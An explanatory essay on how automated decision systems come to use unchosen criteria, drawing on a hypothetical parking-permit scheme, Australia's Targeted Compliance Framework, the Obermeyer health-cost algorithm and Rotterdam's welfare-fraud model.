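# How automated decision systems come to use criteria that nobody formally chose

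## What does it mean that nobody chose a system's criteria?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or scores, ranks or flags cases for people to decide. Governments use such systems to pay benefits, sort visa applications and pick tax returns for audit. Companies use them to screen job applicants, price insurance and grant credit. A system's criteria are anything in it that changes who gets which outcome: rules, input variables, weights, cut-offs, prediction targets or instructions in a prompt.

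Often nobody chose the criteria that an automated decision system uses, or at least nobody can find the person who did. Such criteria come from staff habit, patches to old code, whatever data was at hand, a supplier's default settings or a hastily written prompt. A risk profile, which is a set of characteristics that an organisation uses to decide which people or cases to check, can start this way too.

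### Which systems count

An automated decision system can be simple. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most Canadian federal departments, covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and lists simple rules among its techniques, along with regression and neural networks. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds generative AI but excludes a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18 where a regulation sets that age, because the check replaces no judgment. Section 11546.45.5 of the California Government Code is narrower. It covers processes that derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so a table of points that a clerk typed into a spreadsheet might well fall outside it. The Canadian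 definition is more useful here because some of the best-documented cases involve simple rules.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) sorts automation by where its rules come from. Programmers may translate a written policy into code. A model may learn to imitate people's past decisions, as essay-marking software imitates teachers. Or a model may use records to learn which features predict some outcome, such as loan default, and the organisation then acts on the predictions. Language models don't fit this scheme neatly, because someone writes an instruction in ordinary words and the model applies it using whatever it learned in training.

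A tool that only ranks cases for staff still affects what happens to people. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applicants red, amber or green. Applicants from a list of "suspect" nationalities automatically got red, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The Home Office argued that the tool allocated applications and did not decide them. But a red rating brought closer scrutiny, and Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, notes that applications from certain nationalities failed more often and took longer. Campaigners quoted by the immigration news service EIN said that each extra refusal also fed back into the risk score for that nationality.

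European data protection law has started to cover systems that leave the final decision to a person. The law restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, which seems to exclude such systems. But in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. Palmiotto expects that test to be harder to apply where officials keep some real discretion, and I see no reason to doubt it.

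### A parking permit

Suppose a city sells cheap parking permits to residents. Some people claim an address where they don't live, and the city has only two inspectors, so it uses software to score every claim for fraud. A claim gets 30 points if the car's registration shows a different address, 25 if the claimant moved in less than six months ago, 10 if the claimant rents and 10 if the address already has two permits. At 60 points the software flags the claim, and the city withholds the permit until an inspector visits, which can take six weeks.

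A nurse who moved in three months ago, rents her flat and hasn't yet re-registered her car scores 65, so she has to wait. A man who has owned his house for twenty years and lends his permit to a cousin from the suburbs scores 0 and gets his renewal the same day. Without the 10 points for renting, the nurse would score 55, which is under the cut-off (the score above or below which a case is treated differently). Renting is therefore a criterion in the exact sense that it changed her outcome.

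| Criterion | In the example | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|
| Input variables | Car registration, time at the address, renting, permits per address | A policy officer who had studied fraud, or an analyst who used the columns the database happened to have |
| Weights | 30, 25, 10 and 10 points | A statistician fitting past cases, an inspector going by experience, or a programmer who needed some numbers to test the code |
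| Cut-off | 60 points | A manager weighing fraud against delay, the supplier, or a team leader who saw that 60 gave two inspectors a full week |
| Outcome being predicted | "Permit withdrawn after a visit" | The head of parking, or an analyst who wanted records of fraud and had only records of withdrawals |
| Consequence of a flag | The permit waits for the visit | The council, in a by-law, or a developer who had to send flagged claims somewhere |

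The consequence of a flag is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the scoring. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives a hypothetical from lending. One creditor automatically rejects everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50 percent, while a local credit union sends everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. Even if both used the same model, the creditor would reject an applicant at 55 percent, while the credit union would have a loan officer consider the application.

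"Permit withdrawn after a visit" is the system's target variable, the recorded outcome that a model is built to predict. It differs from fraud because it includes honest people who were out both times the inspector rang and misses every cheat whom nobody visited. Barocas and colleagues call this a target of convenience, one that decision makers choose because the data is easy to get. Their example is police forces that predict arrests because they cannot observe all crime.

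A withdrawn permit is therefore also a proxy variable, a measurable feature that stands in for something else. People choose some proxies deliberately, as when a hospital uses the cost of a patient's care to stand for illness, but postcode can stand for ethnicity without anyone intending it.

Accidental proxies can lead to indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The points for renting would be an example if most of the city's immigrants rent and renting has no bearing on fraud. US law has a similar doctrine, disparate impact, which allows a defence of "business necessity". As Selbst and Barocas describe it, the defence depends on whether the criterion fits the legitimate trait it stands in for closely enough, and whether an equally effective method would have discriminated less. An organisation that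 never had a reason for using the criterion is poorly placed to make that defence.

### The four parts of a formal choice

A criterion is formally chosen when someone with the authority to approve it does so, gives a reason, records the decision in writing and sets a date for review. The record for the points for renting could be very short: the head of parking approved them on 3 March because false claims were twice as common among tenants in 400 visits to randomly chosen addresses, and she will review them next March.

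In government, the authority to set criteria comes from legislation. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, legislation should authorise each rule in a system, and settled policy should support it. In a company, the authority comes from the board or a manager to whom the board has delegated it. In both settings, decisions can easily pass to people without that authority. Barocas and colleagues point out that when a written policy is vague, programmers may fill the gap with their own judgment and so end up making policy. If the parking policy mentions only "recent arrivals", a programmer has to choose a cutoff, such as six months.

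Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that why those in control of a system are entitled to decide has had much less attention than whether its decisions are fair. The usual remedy is to name a decision owner, who must approve the system's criteria and any change to them, and who answers for them. But approving a system doesn't necessarily mean approving its criteria. Under the 2023 text of the Canadian directive, a department's deputy head had to approve the operation of high-impact systems, and the Treasury Board had to approve the operation of those with the highest impact. An official could give that approval in good faith without ever hearing about the points for renting.

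Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if he applies this rule consistently, it is still arbitrary, because the colour has nothing to do with winning races.

Criteria are harder to justify in a learned model, because nobody can reasonably be expected to give a separate reason for each of ten thousand weights. A person can instead approve the target, the permitted inputs, the fitting method and the cut-off. The reason for the weights is then that they help to predict the target. This is a real reason, arguably a better one than many committees give for their criteria, but it is only as good as the target. If the analyst chose "permit withdrawn after a visit" as the target because no other column was available, the whole model depends on a choice that no one with authority made.

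A good **record** gives a system traceability, the ability to follow a rule in the software back to the law, policy or decision that authorises it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests attaching a source citation to every rule, down to the subsection. Its guide also advises agencies to keep old versions of their rules where they may have to decide backdated cases. Selbst and Barocas would also have developers document the options they considered and dropped, since the finished model shows no trace of them. An inventory is a maintained list of the models or decision systems an organisation uses, often called a register when it is public. It helps people find the systems, but a list of systems does not by itself record their criteria.

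Criteria become outdated, and a review date obliges someone to check them. The Canadian directive set a two-year review cycle, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the fourth review led to amendments in June 2025. Reviews can also matter legally. In Britain, the streaming tool's successor relies on a ministerial authorisation that permits closer scrutiny by nationality. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* found that the tool appeared to comply with equality law, but that the Home Office needed to keep its reviews up to date to maintain compliance. A criteria review is a fuller exercise that examines each criterion in a system for authority, relevance, effect on groups and alternatives.

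### Unchosen, or chosen badly

"Nobody chose it" is a narrower complaint than it sounds. Suppose a temporary programmer typed in the 10 points for renting to test a screen, and they stayed. That is a criterion nobody approved. More often there is no single moment to point to, only accretion: the gradual build-up of criteria through many small changes, none of which anyone treated as a decision about criteria. (Whether responsibility then disappears or only spreads over many people is a separate matter.)

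Suppose the head of parking did approve the points, because an inspector told her that tenants lie. She would then have chosen the criterion for a bad reason, which a tenants' association could challenge.

The visa tool is a different case, because officials seem to have chosen its list of nationalities deliberately. The Equality Act allows extra scrutiny by nationality under a ministerial authorisation, and the Home Office maintained that the tool complied with the Act. The problem was that the people the list disadvantaged couldn't see it, and Palmiotto reports that the full details remained unknown even after the Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020.

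Publishing a criterion doesn't justify it either. If the city published its whole points table, every resident would know that renters lose 10 points, but no one at the city could explain why.

A criterion can also start with all four parts in place and later become outdated. Suppose the head of parking had good evidence for the 30 points on car registration. Two years later, the leasing companies start registering cars at their own head offices, and every resident with a leased car now has half the points needed for a flag. Nobody did anything wrong in approving the rule, but someone may be at fault for not reviewing it since.

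### When the results look good

Suppose three out of four inspections in the parking city turn up a false claim. It is tempting to conclude that it hardly matters who picked the criteria. (The figure covers only the homes that inspectors visited, but leave that aside.)

If the software has the nurse's moving date wrong, she can send in her lease. But she can't rebut the argument for counting renting against her, because nobody has ever made one. Telling her how the score works doesn't help much. Selbst and Barocas distinguish describing a model's rules from explaining why those are the rules, and most techniques for explaining models only describe the rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman expects a statement of reasons to explain why the agency preferred its decision to the alternatives, and considers a printout of the outcome insufficient. No one can honestly write such a statement for a criterion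 that came from a test screen.

The city also has a problem, though it may take years to show. Barocas and colleagues imagine a second season for their coach, in which sneaker colour does predict speed. The only supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and in this imagined town runners with bigger feet are faster. The blue team keeps winning until another shop opens and sells blue sneakers in every size. A coach who had written down why blue worked would know that the new shop mattered. When nobody chose the criterion, there is no such record, and nobody is assigned to watch for changes like the new shop.

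## How do rules accumulate in software as laws and policies change?

The coach's rule stopped working when a new shop opened. Public agencies also face changes in circumstances, and parliaments and ministers keep amending the rules that agency software applies. Each amendment passes through several people before it becomes code, and most of them have no authority to alter the amendment.

### From by-law to patch

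Suppose the parking city has a by-law that lets the council withdraw a permit if the holder no longer lives at the address, unless the absence is temporary. The by-law doesn't define "temporary", so a policy officer settles on three months. The councillors never voted on that figure, but it is reasonable, and it is a formal choice if the head of parking approves it with a reason and a review date.

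An analyst then writes a business rule, which is a statement of policy precise enough to program: "If the holder has not confirmed the address within 28 days of our letter, withdraw the permit." Failing to answer a letter now counts as having moved out. The rule also drops the by-law's word "may", which left the council free to let a resident keep the permit. "Consider withdrawing the permit" is hard to program, so the business rule withdraws it every time.

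Next, a programmer turns the business rule into program logic and has to settle questions the analyst never considered. The database holds the date the system generated the letter, so she counts the 28 days from then, and residents lose the days the letter spends in the post. The reply form has a box for hospital stays but none for other absences, so a man who spends two months looking after his mother in another town can't claim the exception, although he clearly qualifies.

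Programmers then make patches, which are small changes to a system that is already running. During a postal strike in the north of the city, a programmer adds a line that exempts northern postcodes. The strike ends but the line stays, so a resident's postcode now affects whether she can lose her permit. A year later the council extends the limit on temporary absence from three months to six. Someone updates the main rule but misses a copy of the old test in the code for reminder letters. A woman who is away for four months keeps her permit but gets a letter threatening to withdraw it.

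This is accretion. The policy officer knowingly chose three months, and the council openly changed it to six. But nobody treated the other changes as decisions about criteria, and none of them appear in the by-law.

### From caseworkers to designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) trace how this kind of power moved from caseworkers to designers, partly through the case of the Dutch student grants office. Before computers, its officials decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They also used plenty of arbitrary criteria. They gave one girl less than a boy would have got because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

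The office began installing computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store students' details and print the officials' decisions. As the computers took over more of the work, the office had to formalise more of the assessment. Bovens and Zouridis call the older kind of agency a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still deal with the public, but they fill in fixed templates and follow digital decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software already contains nearly all the decisions, and system analysts and software designers hold the discretion. Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020) contrast this with "unit production", in which a person judged every case.

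In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers had nearly perfected the implementation of the law, but they worried about how to control the designers. The controls on officials, such as a superior's signature or an appeal to a court, mostly apply to one decision about one person, while a designer who settles what a word like "temporary" means decides thousands of cases before any of them has come in.

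In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, and that the changed rules amount to new policy. The programmers don't mean to make policy and have no delegated authority to do so. American agencies traditionally make general rules through a public procedure, and they must give a person notice and a hearing when they decide an individual case. Citron argued that an automated system makes rules and decides cases at the same time, without the safeguards of either process.

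Citron's example of distorted policy is Colorado's public benefits system. After it launched in September 2004, it issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions on food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. That total doesn't show how many errors came from mistranslated rules rather than other causes, such as bad data. Finding out would have been hard because the system kept no record of the facts and law behind each small decision. Claimants at hearings faced the same lack of records, and she expected hearing officers to presume that the computer was right.

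*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the erroneous rules in American benefits systems mostly to mistake or inattention. The difficulty of programming can also shape the policy itself. Citron cites a legal services worker in Massachusetts who said that IT specialists there talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Policies that call for discretion are especially at risk because they are the hardest to turn into code.

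### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia pays income support to unemployed people on condition that they look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, is the set of rules and software for penalising those who don't. A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason can get a demerit. After five demerits in six months and two checks on whether they can meet the requirements, the job seeker enters the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

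Two agencies and outside contractors share the work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the compliance software. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, investigates failures in the Penalty Zone and imposes the penalties. For most job seekers, outside employment companies set the tasks and report who has missed them. DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, holds the legal power to penalise, and the law treats a decision by the software as the Secretary's own.

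DEWR commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the framework in December 2024. Deloitte concluded in its *Statement of Assurance* (2025) that it could not vouch for the integrity of the software's decisions. The designers had planned the system around a rules engine, which keeps the rules apart from the rest of the program so that staff can find and change each one in a single place. As laws and policies changed, programmers often bypassed the engine and wrote fixes directly into the code. Deloitte found thousands of lines of duplicative, conflicting and needlessly complex code. It thought the lack of a dedicated maintenance budget explained some of the decay, but not all of it.

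The department had no traceability map connecting the code with the law. Its written business rules did not reliably match the legislation, and they mixed rules about job seekers with rules that kept the software running, so anyone listing the system's criteria would first have had to work out which rules were criteria. Without a map, programmers also had to search several databases and workflows by hand for every change, and one in a hurry could easily miss a copy of the rule.

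DEWR had published three incidents under the heading of "IT defects". Together they affected 1,326 people.

| What the software did | People affected | Where the error came from, according to Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long (two separate errors) | 1,165 | The original design of 2018 |
| Failed to release people from the Penalty Zone after the removal of a demerit | 73 | The repair of the errors above |
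| Moved people into the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete | 88 | The original design of 2018 |

Deloitte objected to the word "defect" for two of these incidents. The code was doing what its designers had specified in 2018, but they had translated the policy badly. A tester who compares the code with the specification will find a programming error but miss a wrong rule that was coded as specified. Only the incident that affected 73 people was accidentally caused by a patch, while staff were fixing an earlier mistake.

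Sources date the errors differently. Deloitte, following the department's public statement, describes the errors that affected 1,165 people as undetected from July 2018 until July 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) has a timeline in which DEWR's IT staff found one of them in April 2020. The timeline links the other to policy changes in December 2020, which would mean that it arose when the system was amended rather than when it was first designed. The department did not release fixes until August and September 2023. If the timeline is right, some staff knew about a wrong criterion for more than three years while the system kept applying it.

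Deloitte also calculated an error rate by setting the 1,326 people against an average of more than 640,000 cases a month. The result was below 0.01 percent, compared with 5 to 6.5 percent for people who process data by hand. The comparison is weak because the figure seems to work only if someone who spends a year on the framework counts as twelve cases, and in most of those months the software had no penalty to get wrong. More seriously, the count covers only incidents that the department had labelled IT defects, so it leaves out everyone whose payment the software cancelled under a rule that the law no longer supported.

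The review itself warrants some caution. Deloitte reissued the *Statement* in September 2025 because the June version contained errors in its citations and reference entries, but maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the longer final report, a further corrected version replaced that report on 3 February 2026. Faulty citations matter most where the argument relies on published work, as it does for the human error rate and the comparison with other regulators.

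The findings about the code come from interviews with technical staff, internal documents and an examination of the code, so a wrong reference to a journal article doesn't undermine them. But outsiders can't check that evidence, and Deloitte had only restricted access to the older code and couldn't validate live data. "Thousands of lines" is best read as an informed description rather than a measurement. The department did concede the main point in its response to the Ombudsman, acknowledging that neither the original framework nor the 2022 changes had sufficiently translated the law and policy into the IT system.

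### One word in the law

The clearest failure involved no software patch. Until 8 April 2022, the law required decision-makers to reduce or cancel a job seeker's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may". Parliament wanted to allow for cases in which a penalty would be pointless or disproportionate, such as when someone misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

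The software did not change. At a job seeker's third failure in the Penalty Zone, an officer at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer thought not, they recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. An officer was therefore involved in each of these cancellations, but decided only whether there was a reasonable excuse. Nobody then considered whether cancellation was the right response, and the software had no step for doing so.

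The code matched the law on this point for almost four years. It became unlawful when Parliament withdrew its approval of a criterion and the unchanged code kept using it. "Accretion" is the wrong word for this, because nothing was added to the code.

How two agencies missed this is unusually well documented, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman obtained some of their emails. In April 2021 DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill. DEWR described the change from "must" to "may" as added flexibility and said it did not want to change how the process worked at that stage. Services Australia asked for more detail and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia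 raised the matter again, and no record of how it had satisfied itself. The government introduced the bill a month after the meeting.

Inside DEWR, the policy team knew how far the process was automated and assumed that the lawyers did too. The lawyers understood the new wording and assumed that the policy team did, so neither team saw the problem. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments "were therefore never designed to support automation of decisions".

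DEWR argued that the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice, and the memorandum accompanying the bill did state that no change of process was intended. So officials did decide that nothing would change, but they based this on what they had wanted the amendment to do. The Ombudsman thought this belief kept anyone from considering the words Parliament actually passed, which created a broad discretion.

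Both agencies had quality checks, and all of them missed the problem. DEWR tested its software against its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested it against the law. Services Australia had a system for checking whether decisions had support in legislation, but the agency assumed the automatic step was lawful, so the checkers had no reason to question it. A separate team investigated cases in which a customer had suffered serious harm, but it looked for poor administration, and these cancellations would have appeared to be handled properly.

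Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without announcing the pause, and first briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but thought the draft advice gave the department enough reason to act well before July. In the Ombudsman's opinion, the department passed the risk of being wrong to the job seekers by continuing the cancellations.

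The cancellations affected 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published that December, put the number of unlawful decisions at 985. The department's review covered every cancellation under this power in the period, so the error rate for this power was 100 percent, not 0.01 percent. Nobody knows how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if an officer had considered their circumstances.

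First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, but on average only 16 percent of the people using the government's main employment service over roughly the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading and language. These figures don't show that the automatic step treated anyone differently, since the earlier stages had already determined who reached the Penalty Zone. But the people who reached it were often those an officer might have had reason to use the new discretion for.

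### Stopping and restarting the software

DEWR also had trouble turning parts of the system off. On 24 September 2024 it paused another kind of cancellation, for people who fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to. Staff had found nearly the same mistake as the parking programmer's. The software counted the 28 days from the notice of the original failure instead of the notice to reconnect, which gave people two days too few.

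After that pause, another 45 people had their payments cancelled. They are separate from the 964, whose payments were cancelled under a different section of the Act. DEWR told Deloitte that errors in its internal processes were the cause. Deloitte's first urgent recommendation was to stop the compliance software from sending cancellations to Services Australia's computers when the Secretary had paused them. Evidently nothing had reliably blocked such cancellations, so even an explicit decision by the Secretary, who had full authority, did not reliably change what the system did.

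Compensation has been slow. By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the scheme neither fair nor reasonable, partly because job seekers who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses the agencies had caused. In October 2026 the department began inviting people to claim under a wider scheme.

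The framework is now partly back in operation. In August 2026, DEWR's Secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused powers would return in stages, each only once he was satisfied that the software complied with the law. The department and Services Australia have also agreed on a protocol for who consults whom when either helps draft legislation. On 26 October, DEWR resumed cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing suitable work. The cancellation power that affected the 964 remains paused, probably until early 2027. The government has promised that people will take part in key decisions under the remaining powers and use discretion where the law requires it. The government has set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to the Australian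 news site The Point (2026).

Welfare groups on the department's advisory panel opposed the restart. In a joint statement, published in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), they complained that DEWR had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They said there were more than 80,000 cancellations under the resumed rules in a single year before the pause. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally, far more than official reviews have confirmed. The Ombudsman's second report notes concerns about the reconnection cancellations, but its investigation focused on the 964.

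The groups also pointed to a missing safeguard. The Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a binding set of rules on fairness, transparency and freedom from bias in digital employment services. DEWR had a draft in 2022 but postponed it after the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, to align it with wider government reforms. It consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 but had not finalised it when the cancellations resumed the following month.

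## How does the available data come to decide what is predicted and from what?

Programmers wrote the rules in Australia's compliance software, though nobody could later trace all of them to the law. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rules from records of past cases, so the records an organisation happens to keep can determine its criteria before anyone has discussed them.

Suppose the parking city replaces its points table with a model. An analyst gathers 5,000 old claims. For each claim she needs inputs, such as how long the claimant has lived at the address, and a label, which is the recorded outcome. The training program has the model predict each claim's outcome, compares the prediction with the label, and adjusts the model's weights to bring later predictions closer to the labels. The only label on file is still "permit withdrawn after a visit", so the model learns to predict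 withdrawals rather than fraud.

Testing the model won't expose the substitution. The analyst would normally check the model's predictions against the labels of claims held back from training, but those labels record withdrawals too. As Passi and Barocas (2019) explain in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, such a test measures how well a model predicts the label, which may differ from the true outcome. The model could do very well on the test and still be poor at finding fraud.

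### From "quality" to a credit score

Passi and Barocas also documented how a company arrives at a target. One of them spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce business, which they call DataVector, and conducted more than 50 interviews there. The project they describe was for a subsidiary, "CarCorp", that collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these leads to car dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

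Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They did agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to whether the dealer could finance the person's purchase. Dealers approve loans in different ways, so the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan for them.

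Predicting whether a dealer would lend required records of dealers' past decisions, and few dealers shared theirs. The data scientists told the business team to start collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for data already on file and found credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law prevented it from getting exact scores without each person's consent. The new plan was to predict everyone else's scores and treat a high score as a sign that a dealer would lend.

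The suppliers' score ranges didn't line up. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. The model would only have to predict whether someone's score was above or below 500, because market research and some word of mouth indicated that people above 500 were much more likely to get a loan.

This changed who might get a car. Nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching plan, but under the final plan people with scores below 500 might never reach one, even if dealers had lent to people like them before. Nobody seems to have set out to exclude them, and the 500 cutoff appealed partly because it saved work. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the matching plan was fairer, because it would have reproduced any prejudices the dealers already had. The credit-score plan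 might have sent dealers some people they usually ignored. The staff didn't explicitly debate the ethics of either plan.

The project failed. Many people fell in the 476 to 525 range, which straddles the line, and the models were at best slightly better than a coin flip at predicting which side they were on. The team tried free tax data by zip code, which didn't help. It decided against buying a commercial dataset because nobody could tell whether the data would be useful before paying for it. Two months later the company halted the work.

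This model never affected anyone, so the study is evidence of how a target gets chosen rather than of harm. It covers one company, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in other projects there. One of the business analysts later explained the failure by saying that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, many of which no dataset captures. That is a sensible explanation of why credit scores are hard to predict, but it has little to do with the original problem of which leads dealers wanted.

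### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A more serious problem arises when the convenient target is easy to predict. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients, 100 from the north of a town and 100 from the south, and the two groups are equally ill. The clinic has 40 places on an extra nursing care programme. Southern patients live further away and miss more appointments, so the clinic spends $1,200 a year on each of their chronic conditions, compared with $2,000 for northern patients. It ranks all the patients by predicted cost, and its predictions are correct to the dollar.

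| Patients | Conditions each | Yearly cost each | Places if ranked by cost | Places if ranked by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 northern | 6 | $12,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 northern | 4 | $8,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 southern | 6 | $7,200 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 southern | 4 | $4,800 | 0 | 10 |
| 70 northern | 1 | $2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 southern | 1 | $1,200 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by illness, with ties split evenly, gives the north and the south 20 places each, while ranking by cost gives the north 30 and the south 10. Under the cost ranking, a northerner with four conditions comes ahead of a southerner with six. If the clinic had only 30 places, all of them would go to the north. Checking the predictions against the bills would not reveal the problem.

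*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial algorithm. Hospitals and insurers across the United States use it to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same scores.

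The algorithm didn't use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and lower trust in the health system. Ranking patients by cost therefore places Black patients too low for how ill they are, and a more accurate cost forecast won't correct this.

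To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target each time. They held back a third of the data to test the models.

| What the model predicted | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
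| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The paper's abstract gives a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but this comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation shows how far the original ranking was from treating equally ill patients equally. None of the three models produced a top group with close to 46.5 percent Black patients.

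Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 percent.

The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. These programmes exist partly to save money, and insurance claims record costs precisely, whereas health has no single agreed measure. The manufacturer was also following the rest of its industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, it too judged them by how well they predicted cost. But hospitals were using the scores to find the patients with the greatest need. If a hospital board had been asked to approve "extra nursing for the patients we expect to cost most", it might have wanted to know which patients tend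 to cost less.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because a condition is counted only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients see doctors less often than equally ill White patients, the true gap may be larger than one illness.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent, in this experiment on existing records. The two groups began an unpaid collaboration to develop better health measures for a future version of the algorithm, but the paper came too early to show whether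 hospitals went on to enrol different patients.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda, recommends checking whether a proposed target also predicts related outcomes. Cost would have passed that check easily, because the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5 percent of all active chronic conditions, more than three times their share. To catch the problem, a developer would have to compare the groups. Outside health care, researchers who audited a Danish child-protection tool found that it too relied on an unsuitable proxy, in this case for maltreatment.

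### Rotterdam's 315 variables

An organisation's records also determine what it can predict from. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists obtained the model and its code through public records requests, and found the training data in the source code of a page of charts, where the city had accidentally left it.

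The model used 315 variables to give each of about 30,000 recipients a score between 0 and 1. The city referred the highest-scoring tenth for investigation, though this cut-off may have reflected staff numbers as much as risk. It typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes, who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

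Many of the variables were things that a welfare office writes down. Dozens described appointments and other contact with the city. Others gave the number of days someone had lived at an address or had money problems. The variables also included caseworkers' personal impressions. The Pulitzer Center gives the example of a note that a woman's clothing, makeup or hairstyle was unsuitable for a job application. A caseworker might write that to help her find work, without knowing that it could affect whether the city investigated her for fraud.

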